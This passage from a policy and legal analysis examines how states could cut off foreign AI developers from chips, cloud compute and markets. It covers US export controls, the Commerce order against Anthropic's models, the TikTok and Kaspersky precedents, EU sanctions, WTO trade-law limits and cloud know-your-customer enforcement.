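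For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The opinions were still on the BIS website in the summer of 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

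The November rule tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips. BIS can clearly require a licence to send chips abroad, and can attach conditions on their use, as it did in January 2026 when it required Chinese buyers of certain chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. The November rule goes further. If a foreign data centre takes on a restricted customer, BIS treats the new use of its chips as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law does cover.

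This argument is good against a supplier that knows, when it ships the chips, who will use them. It is weaker against a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully and has since only signed a new customer. In that case, BIS is in effect licensing a service. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule. The firm also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

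BIS's claim that some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023 is harder to defend. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" based in China or Macau but did not expressly mention computing power supplied as a service (National Law Review, 2026). *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restated the requirement in May, again without mentioning remote access. In it, BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips, but this applied only to operators who were otherwise obeying export law, so it does not disprove BIS's claim. Still, a company accused over a rental in 2024 could fairly argue that BIS itself had published advice that the rental was legal.

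Few companies will want to test this in court. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in November that Nvidia would stop selling chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. BIS uses the same threshold in its disputed reading of the 2023 rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the matter for future cases by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, a US House bill that would add remote access to the acts that BIS can license and punish. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but it does not lower the level of intent that prosecutors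 must prove for a criminal conviction.

Opponents of the November rule can point out, as WilmerHale does, that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS could reply that Congress sometimes clarifies powers an agency already has. A judge would probably give more weight to the wording of the existing statute than to a bill that never passed, but BIS's earlier support for the bill makes its new position less convincing.

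The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not approved it by mid-November, and it was still not law in early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

A narrower provision may pass sooner. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act includes a provision to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an updated version would permanently ban both remote access to the most advanced chips and their sale to China. Eastland describes the sales ban as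 lasting at least 18 months, so its length will depend on the final text.

Either version would give the restriction on Chinese companies a much stronger legal basis, but neither would cover a badly supervised developer in, say, Brazil. The Remote Access Security Act is broader because it does not name countries, and a Commerce Secretary could perhaps decide that an unsupervised laboratory's use of American chips poses a serious risk.

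### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, rested on a claim that access to an AI model is itself an export. Anthropic received the department's letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

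Reopening the models only to Americans would have been awkward for Anthropic's customers. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh expected that each US customer would then benefit from knowing which of its staff could lawfully use the models.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. The department gave two legal grounds.

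| Legal ground | What it allows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, section 4817(b)(1) | Interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security | Commerce may have skipped the required consultation and public notice |
| Export Administration Regulations, section 744.22(b) | A licence requirement when an item could reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia | The letter applied to every foreigner, including allies' citizens |

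Within a week, members of Congress raised the difficulty with the first ground. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public before identifying the models as an emerging technology.

Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq says two more things were new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, make or use some item, and Commerce did not identify the item in its letter. Commerce also treated API access as a "release" of technology, contrary to its three advisory opinions. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported a military-intelligence risk, given what the models could reportedly do in a cyberattack, but finds no precedent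 for basing a worldwide licence requirement on such a risk.

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5 remained under the requirement until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

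An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The court appears not to have ruled, and the withdrawal may have left it little to decide. The episode shows that Commerce was prepared to call API access an export and that a large company obeyed within hours, but not that Commerce's reading of the law was correct.

The letter also concerned an American developer's foreign users. When a foreign developer serves Americans, its model stays abroad and the answers come into the United States, so export law gives Washington no obvious way to stop the service. The letter's theory that using a model remotely counts as an export would matter more for a foreign developer that depends on American services. If the theory is right, using other American software on a cloud might count too, and Commerce could cut off the developer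 in B even if that developer rented too few chips to trigger the November rule. But the theory is of little use against open-weight models, because US export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to download.

### App stores and the TikTok law

A government needs power over distribution channels to keep a foreign service out. President Trump first tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions statute. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because IEEPA does not let a president restrict "informational materials" such as films and photographs. The same exception might cover a chatbot's answers.

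Congress therefore passed a special law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, in April 2024. It gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's US business. If ByteDance did not sell in time, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States, and barred hosting companies from providing the storage or computing to keep it running there. The law's definition of hosting expressly includes cloud hosting. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each user who gets or keeps access because of a violation, so an app store that supplied a million people would risk $5 billion. Users face no penalty.

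The president can apply the law to other apps from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if he finds that they are a significant threat to national security. But the law covers only services with more than a million monthly users on which people can create content for other users to see. A chatbot that shows each conversation only to the user who started it may not qualify, so the law might not reach DeepSeek's app without an amendment.

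The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok and a group of its users had argued that it violated freedom of speech. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but decided that the law did not target particular opinions, because the government's worry about Chinese access to the personal data of 170 million American users had nothing to do with what those users said. The government therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, which required it to show that the law served an important interest and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

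The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on both points. Chinese law can oblige companies to help the intelligence services, and the Court did not require proof that Beijing had already used TikTok's data. ByteDance could also keep the app available by selling it. The Court did not rely on the government's second reason, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans watched, and it stressed that its decision was narrow.

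TikTok went offline in the United States late on 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google kept it out of their stores until 13 February. By then Trump, back in office, had ordered a 75-day pause, which he later extended several times. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. His attorney general wrote to the companies that they had broken no law by carrying TikTok. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the US business into a joint venture led by American investors and kept just under 20 per cent.

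These events show that a law aimed at app stores and hosts can remove a very popular service overnight. They also raise concerns about the rule of law, because companies spent a year relying on a president's promise to ignore a statute. The judgment is useful mainly as a guide to how a court would assess an oversight-based restriction. The court would want evidence that poor supervision of a particular kind of model endangers Americans, and would ask whether a milder measure would be enough. The company exemption described earlier could help the government, as the option to sell did in the TikTok case. But Congress acted against TikTok because it feared that Beijing had too much control over ByteDance, which is almost the opposite of weak oversight.

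### The ban on Kaspersky

The Commerce Department has another power over incoming software that it can use without a new act of Congress for each case. A 2019 executive order based on IEEPA allows it to prohibit information technology deals that involve a "foreign adversary" and pose an unacceptable risk. It first used this power to impose a complete ban in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company.

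Commerce could restrict Kaspersky without proving that it had spied on anyone. It argued that antivirus software has deep access to a computer, that Russia could order the company to exploit this, and that Kaspersky could install malicious code or hold back updates. Kaspersky had to stop new US sales on 20 July. It had to stop providing updates on 29 September, which gave customers 100 days from the announcement to find a replacement. Customers could lawfully keep using the software after that, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

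Kaspersky received a preliminary decision and could respond before the ban. It offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the US Commerce Department decided that no such measure would be enough while Russia had power over the company, so better technical supervision would not have prevented the ban. The case is a close precedent for banning an AI model that needs constant contact with its developer, provided the developer comes from a country Commerce calls an adversary. The list of adversaries has included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and Commerce can add a country only for conduct seriously harmful to US security. Failing to staff an AI regulator seems unlikely to meet that standard.

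### European sanctions on cloud and AI services

The European Union avoids much of the American argument about exports because its sanctions on Russia explicitly cover services. Since October 2022 the EU has barred European companies from providing IT consulting to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. In December 2023 it added business-management and industrial-design software. The ban covers providing the software as well as selling it, so it includes cloud subscriptions. In October 2025 the EU added high-performance computing and AI services, including access to models. There are exceptions, but an American official would need the Remote Access Security Act to write the same basic rule.

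The EU can also freeze the assets of a named company, which forbids Europeans to make money or other economic resources available to it. On 18 July 2025 it did this to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. A few days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, saying that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the interruption. Microsoft restored the service within two days, before the court ruled, and said it was talking to the EU about continuing it.

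Microsoft never fully explained its legal reasoning. Its European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions, and it may have decided that stopping service was safer than working out exactly what the sanctions required. A decision in Brussels thus interrupted office software in India, where the sanctions had no legal force. A badly worded oversight-based restriction could similarly cut off customers it was not meant to affect.

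### Which powers weak oversight could trigger

None of these laws mentions the quality of a country's AI supervision. The table shows how broadly each could apply, and it includes the Remote Access Security Act as if it had passed.

| Power | What triggers it now | Could weak oversight alone trigger it? | Notice and review for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on chips | Destination, or the customer's headquarters | Probably, if BIS changed its rules | No right to a prior hearing; licence application, appeal within BIS and limited court review |
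| Remote Access Security Act (not in force) | A serious risk from remote use | Possibly | Much the same as for chips |
| TikTok law | Control from one of four countries, and a security threat | No | Public notice, at least 30 days before the president decides; review by a federal appeals court |
| Commerce power used against Kaspersky | A link to a foreign adversary, and an unacceptable risk | No | Preliminary decision, 30 days to reply, then the courts |
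| EU sanctions | A unanimous foreign-policy decision by member states | In principle | Reasons and a chance to object, often after the measure begins; review by the EU's courts |

Chip exports are the most promising target for restrictions because the Export Control Reform Act allows controls that significantly further US foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security could state that it wants other countries to supervise frontier developers, then require a licence for chips sent to countries that do not. It already considers how well five governments enforce export controls. Extending such a rule to computing power rented from foreign data centres would be legally doubtful until Congress passes one of its bills on the subject.

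A president could declare a new emergency over poorly supervised AI under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, so a ban on payments or computing services might survive a legal challenge. A ban on a chatbot itself would face the same exemption for informational materials that led courts to block the TikTok ban in 2020.

In Europe, member states could in principle sanction developers from a country that refused to cooperate after serious accidents, since EU foreign policy includes protecting the Union's security. But any one government could veto the plan. Restrictions under the AI Act do not require unanimity, but they depend on the provider's conduct, so a careful company from a badly supervised country would keep its access.

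US export law gives affected companies the least protection. Congress exempted BIS's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decisions in court. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a foreign developer with no American presence may have few constitutional rights. The November rule also lets BIS send individual companies letters about chips, much like the one that gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply.

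European courts look more closely at reasons and evidence, though they also let governments act quickly. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld an immediate ban on RT France, a Russian state broadcaster, even though the Council had not heard the company first. The ban covered internet providers and apps as well as television. The EU is also unusual in letting foreign governments sue. In 2021 its Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela could challenge sanctions that affected it, although Venezuela later lost the case. A right to sue matters for an oversight list because the host would be judging the home state's conduct, and none of the American procedures in the table gives that state a formal right to answer.

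A host state that wanted to use such a list would therefore be safest passing a new statute. The statute could make inadequate oversight grounds for cutting off access, define it by published criteria, and specify which cloud providers or app stores must act. It could also give the developer and its government time to reply before access ends.

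## Whether trade law permits the restriction

A new statute could be lawful under the host state's domestic law and still violate the state's obligations to other countries. Most trading nations belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how a member may treat foreign companies. The most important of these agreements for AI sold across borders is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995.

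No WTO ruling appears to have dealt with AI. The closest case is *Argentina – Financial Services*, in which Argentina treated foreign financial companies worse if their home countries did not share tax information. An oversight-based restriction would similarly treat foreign AI developers worse if their home countries did not share accident records.

### How GATS applies to an API

GATS covers services supplied across a border to a customer who stays at home, as when an accountant in country A uses an AI model hosted abroad. It treats a service as coming from the territory from which it is supplied, and a supplier as belonging to the country under whose law it is organised. If a developer is organised under B's law and its servers are in C, A's restriction could affect both B's supplier and C's service, and either government might complain.

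The most-favoured-nation duty is the hardest to avoid. A member must treat services and suppliers from any other member no less favourably than "like" services and suppliers from any other country, even in markets it never promised to open. Members could claim exemptions when they joined, but adding one later requires the other members' permission.

Market access depends on what each WTO member wrote into its schedule of commitments, which in most cases dates from the 1990s. The classification of services usually used in these schedules was drawn up in 1991 and has no entry for AI. A bookkeeping model sold through an API fits fairly well under data processing, while an AI tutor might count as education. A host state cannot escape a commitment just because its wording predates the technology. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings as covering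 electronic distribution. Trager and colleagues rely on that ruling, though they concede that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all.

Under GATS, a country that accepts another's licences or certificates for AI companies must also give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs should be accepted too. A group of friendly regulators that accepted only each other's licences would find it hard to meet this requirement.

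These duties do not apply to government purchasing, so keeping DeepSeek off official devices raises few GATS problems. Forbidding A's own cloud companies to rent machines to a developer in B is harder to challenge than blocking the developer's product, because GATS protects foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers. B could still argue that its developer needs those machines to serve users in A. Chips are goods, so a ban on exporting them comes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which prohibits most export bans but has exceptions similar to those in GATS.

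### Argentina's list of uncooperative countries

A 2013 Argentine decree classed a country as cooperative if it exchanged tax information with Argentina under an agreement or had begun negotiating one. Argentina applied eight financial and tax measures to all other countries. For example, it taxed interest paid to foreign lenders at 35 per cent, but treated only 43 per cent of the interest as taxable if the lender was in a cooperative country. On $1,000 of interest, a lender in a cooperative country owed $150.50, while any other foreign lender owed $350.

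One of the eight measures resembled an oversight test. It required a reinsurer from an uncooperative country to prove that its supervisor was similar to Argentina's and had signed an information-sharing agreement with Argentina.

Panama complained to the WTO. In January 2014, with the case under way, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange tax information and were not negotiating one, according to *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman, 2018). The change badly damaged Argentina's defence. It also meant that Argentina was now treating Panama better than Hong Kong. In September 2015 the panel, the group of trade experts that first hears a dispute, found that all eight measures broke the most-favoured-nation duty, according to the WTO's published conclusions. IELP Blog's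 *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015) explains that the panel faulted how Argentina drew up its list but did not object to penalising tax havens as such.

The Appellate Body overturned most of this in April 2016.

| Question | Panel | Appellate Body |
|---|---|---|
| Were services from cooperative and uncooperative countries alike? | Yes, "by reason of origin" | Reversed the finding and took no view on the answer |
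| Can a good regulatory reason make worse treatment acceptable under the duty? | Yes, in some cases | No, only the effect on competition counts |
| Did Argentina break the duty? | Yes, with all eight measures | Reversed the finding, which depended on the services being alike |
| Were the measures necessary to enforce Argentine law? | Yes, for the six that Argentina defended this way | Agreed with the panel's reasoning, according to Delimatsis and Hoekman |
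| Did Argentina apply those six arbitrarily? | Yes, because its list was inconsistent | Did not rule, because neither side appealed |

The WTO Appellate Body's ruling in *Argentina* (2016) lets a panel presume that services are alike if a rule separates them exclusively by origin. The panel in this case had found only that the difference was "due to origin", and had noticed that Argentina's list also depended on how other countries regulated. It therefore needed to examine whether the services competed, using evidence such as their characteristics and customers' preferences, but it had not finished doing so. Tucker's *How to Disappear a Panel Report* (2016) describes how this one question undid all the panel's major findings. The United States had told the Appellate Body that the panel had failed to interpret "like" properly, but took no position on whether the services were alike (USTR's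 *U.S. Third Participant Oral Statement* (2016)).

Argentina therefore prevailed without a ruling on whether a country may list others for refusing to cooperate. Better supervision at home might make a service "unlike" its competitors if that supervision changes what customers choose. Delimatsis and Hoekman think that the Appellate Body reached the right result with the wrong arguments, and that letting likeness depend on regulation invites more disputes. They would have focused on the exception for enforcing domestic law, since Argentina's real target was its own taxpayers. That reasoning would help an AI host state less, because its target would be a foreign developer and, indirectly, a foreign government.

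The Appellate Body also found no basis in the equal-treatment duties for justifying a measure because it cancels an advantage that foreign companies get from lax rules at home. The panel had accepted that reasoning in Argentina's case. A therefore could not defend a ban under those duties by arguing that B's developers save money on safety, and would have to use one of the exceptions.

### What earlier cases demand of an exception

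The GATS exceptions cover measures necessary to protect life, health or public morals, to maintain public order, or to enforce laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety. A member must not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with similar conditions, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

*US – Shrimp* is the best guide to that last condition, even though it concerned goods. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and the certification plan for AI has the same structure. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but rejected the way the United States applied it. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, gave applicants no hearing or written reasons, and negotiated seriously with only some countries.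 They also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness" and made serious efforts to negotiate an agreement on protecting turtles. In 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised system, with the ban still in place.

*US – Gambling* shows how the necessity test works for an online service. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against remote betting. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had opened this market, apparently unintentionally, by listing "other recreational services". A complete ban therefore amounted to a quota of zero. The Appellate Body nevertheless accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. The test weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how far it restricts trade. It then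 considers any milder alternative that the complainant proposes. Antigua argued that the United States should have held talks first, but the Appellate Body did not count this as an alternative because talks might have achieved nothing. The United States still failed the final condition, because another of its laws appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

A separate exception covers national security. Russia relied on the GATT version in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* after it stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Central Asia, and argued that no panel could review its decision. The panel disagreed in 2019. It found that a government can largely define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith, but that a panel can check whether there is a war or "other emergency in international relations". Ordinary political or economic disputes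 are not enough. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test.

GATS uses nearly the same words. An understaffed AI regulator is not an emergency of this kind, though a confrontation over repeated attacks by B's agents might become one. Headquarters-based restrictions fit the exception better because it separately covers goods and services that supply a military establishment, which matches the reasons BIS gave for its November rule. The United States also maintains that each country judges its own security needs and that WTO panels cannot overrule that judgment.

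### Testing a listing rule for AI

Suppose A adopts the listing procedure described earlier, with a hearing, outside assessors and an exemption for developers that accept inspection. B's regulator never answers foreign requests. A lists B and, after several warnings, forbids B's developers to sign new contracts in A.

B could probably show that the services are alike. An accountant choosing between two bookkeeping models compares price and accuracy, and is unlikely to ask who regulates the developers. A would have a better argument if the customers were banks or hospitals and it could show that they insist on well-supervised suppliers. If the services count as alike, B could easily prove the rest of its most-favoured-nation claim, because the ban plainly puts its developers at a disadvantage. If A had also promised to open its market for data processing, B could argue that the ban is a zero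 quota.

A would then need an exception. The exception for protecting life fits a model that could help someone make a weapon, but hardly fits a bookkeeping model. For a bookkeeping model, A would have to show that it was enforcing its own laws. The WTO Appellate Body said that this defence is more likely to work if a government can name the specific rules it is enforcing, which A could not do if it put no safety duties on AI developers.

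Necessity is the hardest part to predict. The panel in the Argentine case accepted six measures partly because none of them was a ban and Panama had not identified a milder alternative. A's measure is a ban, and B would certainly suggest inspecting each developer instead. But A has a good answer. The Appellate Body agreed that Argentina could treat honest and fraudulent transactions alike, because nobody could tell them apart in advance without scrutiny. Likewise, nobody can tell careful developers in B from reckless ones without inspecting them, and the company exemption already offers that inspection.

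A must also show that the ban reduces the danger. The panel gave Argentina credit for deterring tax evasion by its own taxpayers, but A would find it harder to prove that losing customers in A will make B's government hire inspectors. The evidence that a ban reduces the danger is weaker still when the harm begins inside a laboratory, as in the Medicare breach.

On arbitrary discrimination, A's rule looks much like the shrimp law that the Appellate Body approved in 2001, as long as A accepts any supervision that works as well as its own. The rule has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge.

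### Removing the safeguards

If A lists B without a hearing or written reasons, the rule would probably fail for the same reasons the original shrimp law did, even if B's regulator is useless. A could more easily defend a short emergency suspension if a hearing followed quickly.

Dropping the company exemption weakens A's case more, because it removes A's answer to the objection that the restriction is unnecessary. A developer in B could offer to open its laboratory to inspection and A would still deny it access, just as the United States once refused shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods. A might justify excluding developers whose government forbids them to hand over records, but not developers that are free to do so.

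Suppose A keeps every safeguard but leaves an ally off its list, though the ally's regulator also ignores foreign requests. The ban on B would fail for much the same reason as Argentina's list did after Argentina promoted Panama. Giving B a fairer procedure would not help, because the fault is the exemption for A's ally. The IELP Blog notes that, on the panel's approach, any member could bring the complaint. A could correct the fault only by listing its ally too or by removing B.

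### How safe the certification plan would be

Trager and colleagues argue in their appendix that import and export controls on AI are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. They expect the importance of AI's risks to count heavily in the necessity test. They also think controls would probably pass if they worked and followed internationally agreed standards.

This is a fair account of how a government could defend itself, but the appendix makes the plan sound legally safer than it is. It says little about the most-favoured-nation duty, which an import ban on uncertified countries would probably break, and does not mention the Argentine case. It quotes the security exception but leaves out the requirement of an emergency. It also relies on the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers goods and so would not protect a ban on a model sold through an API. The broadest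 version of the plan, which would keep out cars designed with AI from an uncertified country, would be especially hard to defend as necessary, because the car itself may be safe.

The paper's point about international standards is stronger. Argentina relied on standards from FATF and an international tax body, and the panel noted international support for measures like Argentina's. A standard that many governments had agreed on would help A in the same way, and would make favouritism easier to detect.

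Members of the certification scheme could also ask the WTO for a waiver. The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds from financing wars, bars its participants from trading rough diamonds with outsiders, and WTO members have waived their rules for it since 2003. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, but they normally decide by consensus, so a country that expected to fail certification could block one for AI.

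### What a ruling is worth without an appeal court

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the panel's report without binding force. The United States did this after panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022.

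The value of a WTO ruling depends on which countries are involved. The EU, China, Australia and a number of other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration, so a Chinese complaint against an Australian AI ban could end in a binding decision. An American complaint probably could not, because the United States has not joined that agreement. If Australia lost, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

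Winning a WTO case may not achieve much. The WTO does not normally award compensation for past losses. If the loser keeps its rule, the winner may retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits. After successfully challenging US betting laws, Antigua won the right to withhold intellectual-property protection worth $21 million a year from the United States. That was a small sum for the United States, which kept the laws and began withdrawing its trade commitment on gambling.

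Only governments can bring a case, so a careful developer in B would have to persuade B's government to do so. That government's neglect caused the ban, and it might not want a panel to examine its regulator.

### Stricter promises in digital-trade agreements

Some countries have promised each other more than GATS requires. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Australia, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, forbids members from treating a digital product less favourably because it comes from another member. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a similar rule, as does one between the United States and Australia. A downloadable open-weight model fits the usual definition of a digital product quite well, but it is less clear that the definition covers a model that stays on a foreign server and sends back answers.

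These agreements could also interfere with the company exemption. CPTPP members cannot demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of its sale, which might stop A from requiring a developer's code before giving it access. The North American agreement has a similar ban but lets regulators require code for a specific investigation. A could reduce the risk by asking for test access, incident records and training logs instead of source code.

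On security, though, the same agreements are more permissive than WTO rules. They let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, even without a war or an emergency. A host state could therefore find a ban easier to defend under these agreements than under WTO rules if it was willing to justify the ban on security grounds, although an ordinary oversight-based ban could be harder to defend.

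## Whether a cut-off can be enforced

A restriction that satisfies the courts and the WTO can still fail if the companies that must apply it cannot tell whom to cut off. A company that sells API access can usually read the requests but may not know who is behind the account. A network operator can see little more than where traffic goes.

App stores and network operators only have to recognise a developer's product to keep a developer in country B away from users in country A. To deny the developer foreign chips or models, however, cloud providers and API sellers have to recognise the developer itself, which may appear to them as a Singaporean subsidiary, a reseller's customer or several thousand private accounts.

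### Large-scale computing power

Cloud providers have the most control over developers that need thousands of chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, report high-risk customers and refuse service to companies of concern. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer checks are long established.

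Egan and Heim preferred this to banning all Chinese cloud customers. A provider can end a rental at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. They also expected that under a complete ban, American companies would lose market share and China would focus on building its own computing power or find it elsewhere.

Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, which a provider can estimate from its billing records. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At eight-bit precision, the chips could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2 × 10²⁴ if they ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The provider can tell, without reading the customer's data, that this rental alone could not train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, but it cannot tell whether the customer has similar contracts with 50 other companies. They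 therefore want providers to cooperate with one another, and the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking competition law.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect the models on their machines, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers report to regulators, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service. Most of the information they would need is already available to them. It can probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, but not what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. To learn that, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

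Cloud providers are better at applying an oversight list than at judging safety. Once a state has listed a country for failing to oversee its AI developers, a provider only has to find out whether a customer comes from that country. But the largest providers often develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with developers, so they might have to report on their own projects. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a company's internal use of its machines.

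### The customer-identification rule of 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that American cloud companies would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and try to identify the real owners of each account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, along with the expected dates, the computing power and the customer's security practices. The rule covered resellers too. The government could have ordered a provider to close an account if the customer was a malicious hacker or came from a country with a history of sponsoring hackers.

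Commerce planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but appears never to have issued a final version. The reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order Trump himself signed in January 2021, so that half would be easier for his administration to revive. The checks in the November chip rule are narrower because they screen only for companies from the restricted countries.

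A provider can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but under the draft rule or any successor, it would probably have to ask the customer about safety testing and past security breaches. A careless developer could give a false answer.

Some developers would also rent elsewhere. Three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo, and other providers had the rest. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training models, not for running finished ones. Checks on cloud customers could therefore make it hard for the developer in B to train its next frontier model, but might not affect the model the accountant already uses.

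A government may also hesitate to act on what it knows. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, a summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes a dispute over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon and others had for months supported putting the company on the Entity List. According to Trump, the Commerce Secretary may have delayed the decision to avoid a confrontation with China.

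Lawful customers would have to give a foreign government details of their business. A group of French experts warned President Macron that American checks could expose trade secrets and "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which could share selected facts with one another. Cloud companies would confirm only that a report exists. That would be more acceptable to France, but it would not work for a developer whose home regulator fails to oversee it.

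### Controls at the point of use

The operator of a hosted model has more ways to enforce a cut-off, because every request passes through its system. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September study from the University of Chester, examined 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor what customers do, seven help verify records, and seven enforce rules.

Ansari rated each mechanism from 1 (a major vendor already uses the underlying technology commercially) to 4 (it exists only as an idea). Ansari based the ratings on product documentation from May 2026, studying Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's in detail and Amazon's more briefly. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one point more cautious on the other two.

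Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms received a 1, including all seven for enforcement. Vendors can already identify accounts, trace and cap each customer's requests, restrict the regions where a model runs, filter its answers and shut down a deployment. A regulator that wanted API sellers to exclude a listed developer would not need new technology.

But a 1 means only that a product exists, not that it would withstand attempts to defeat it. Ansari tested each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as an ordinary user or the company that runs the model. Regional restrictions were adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against two and inadequate against two, and did not apply to the other six. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a company that ran the model itself and had the resources of a state.

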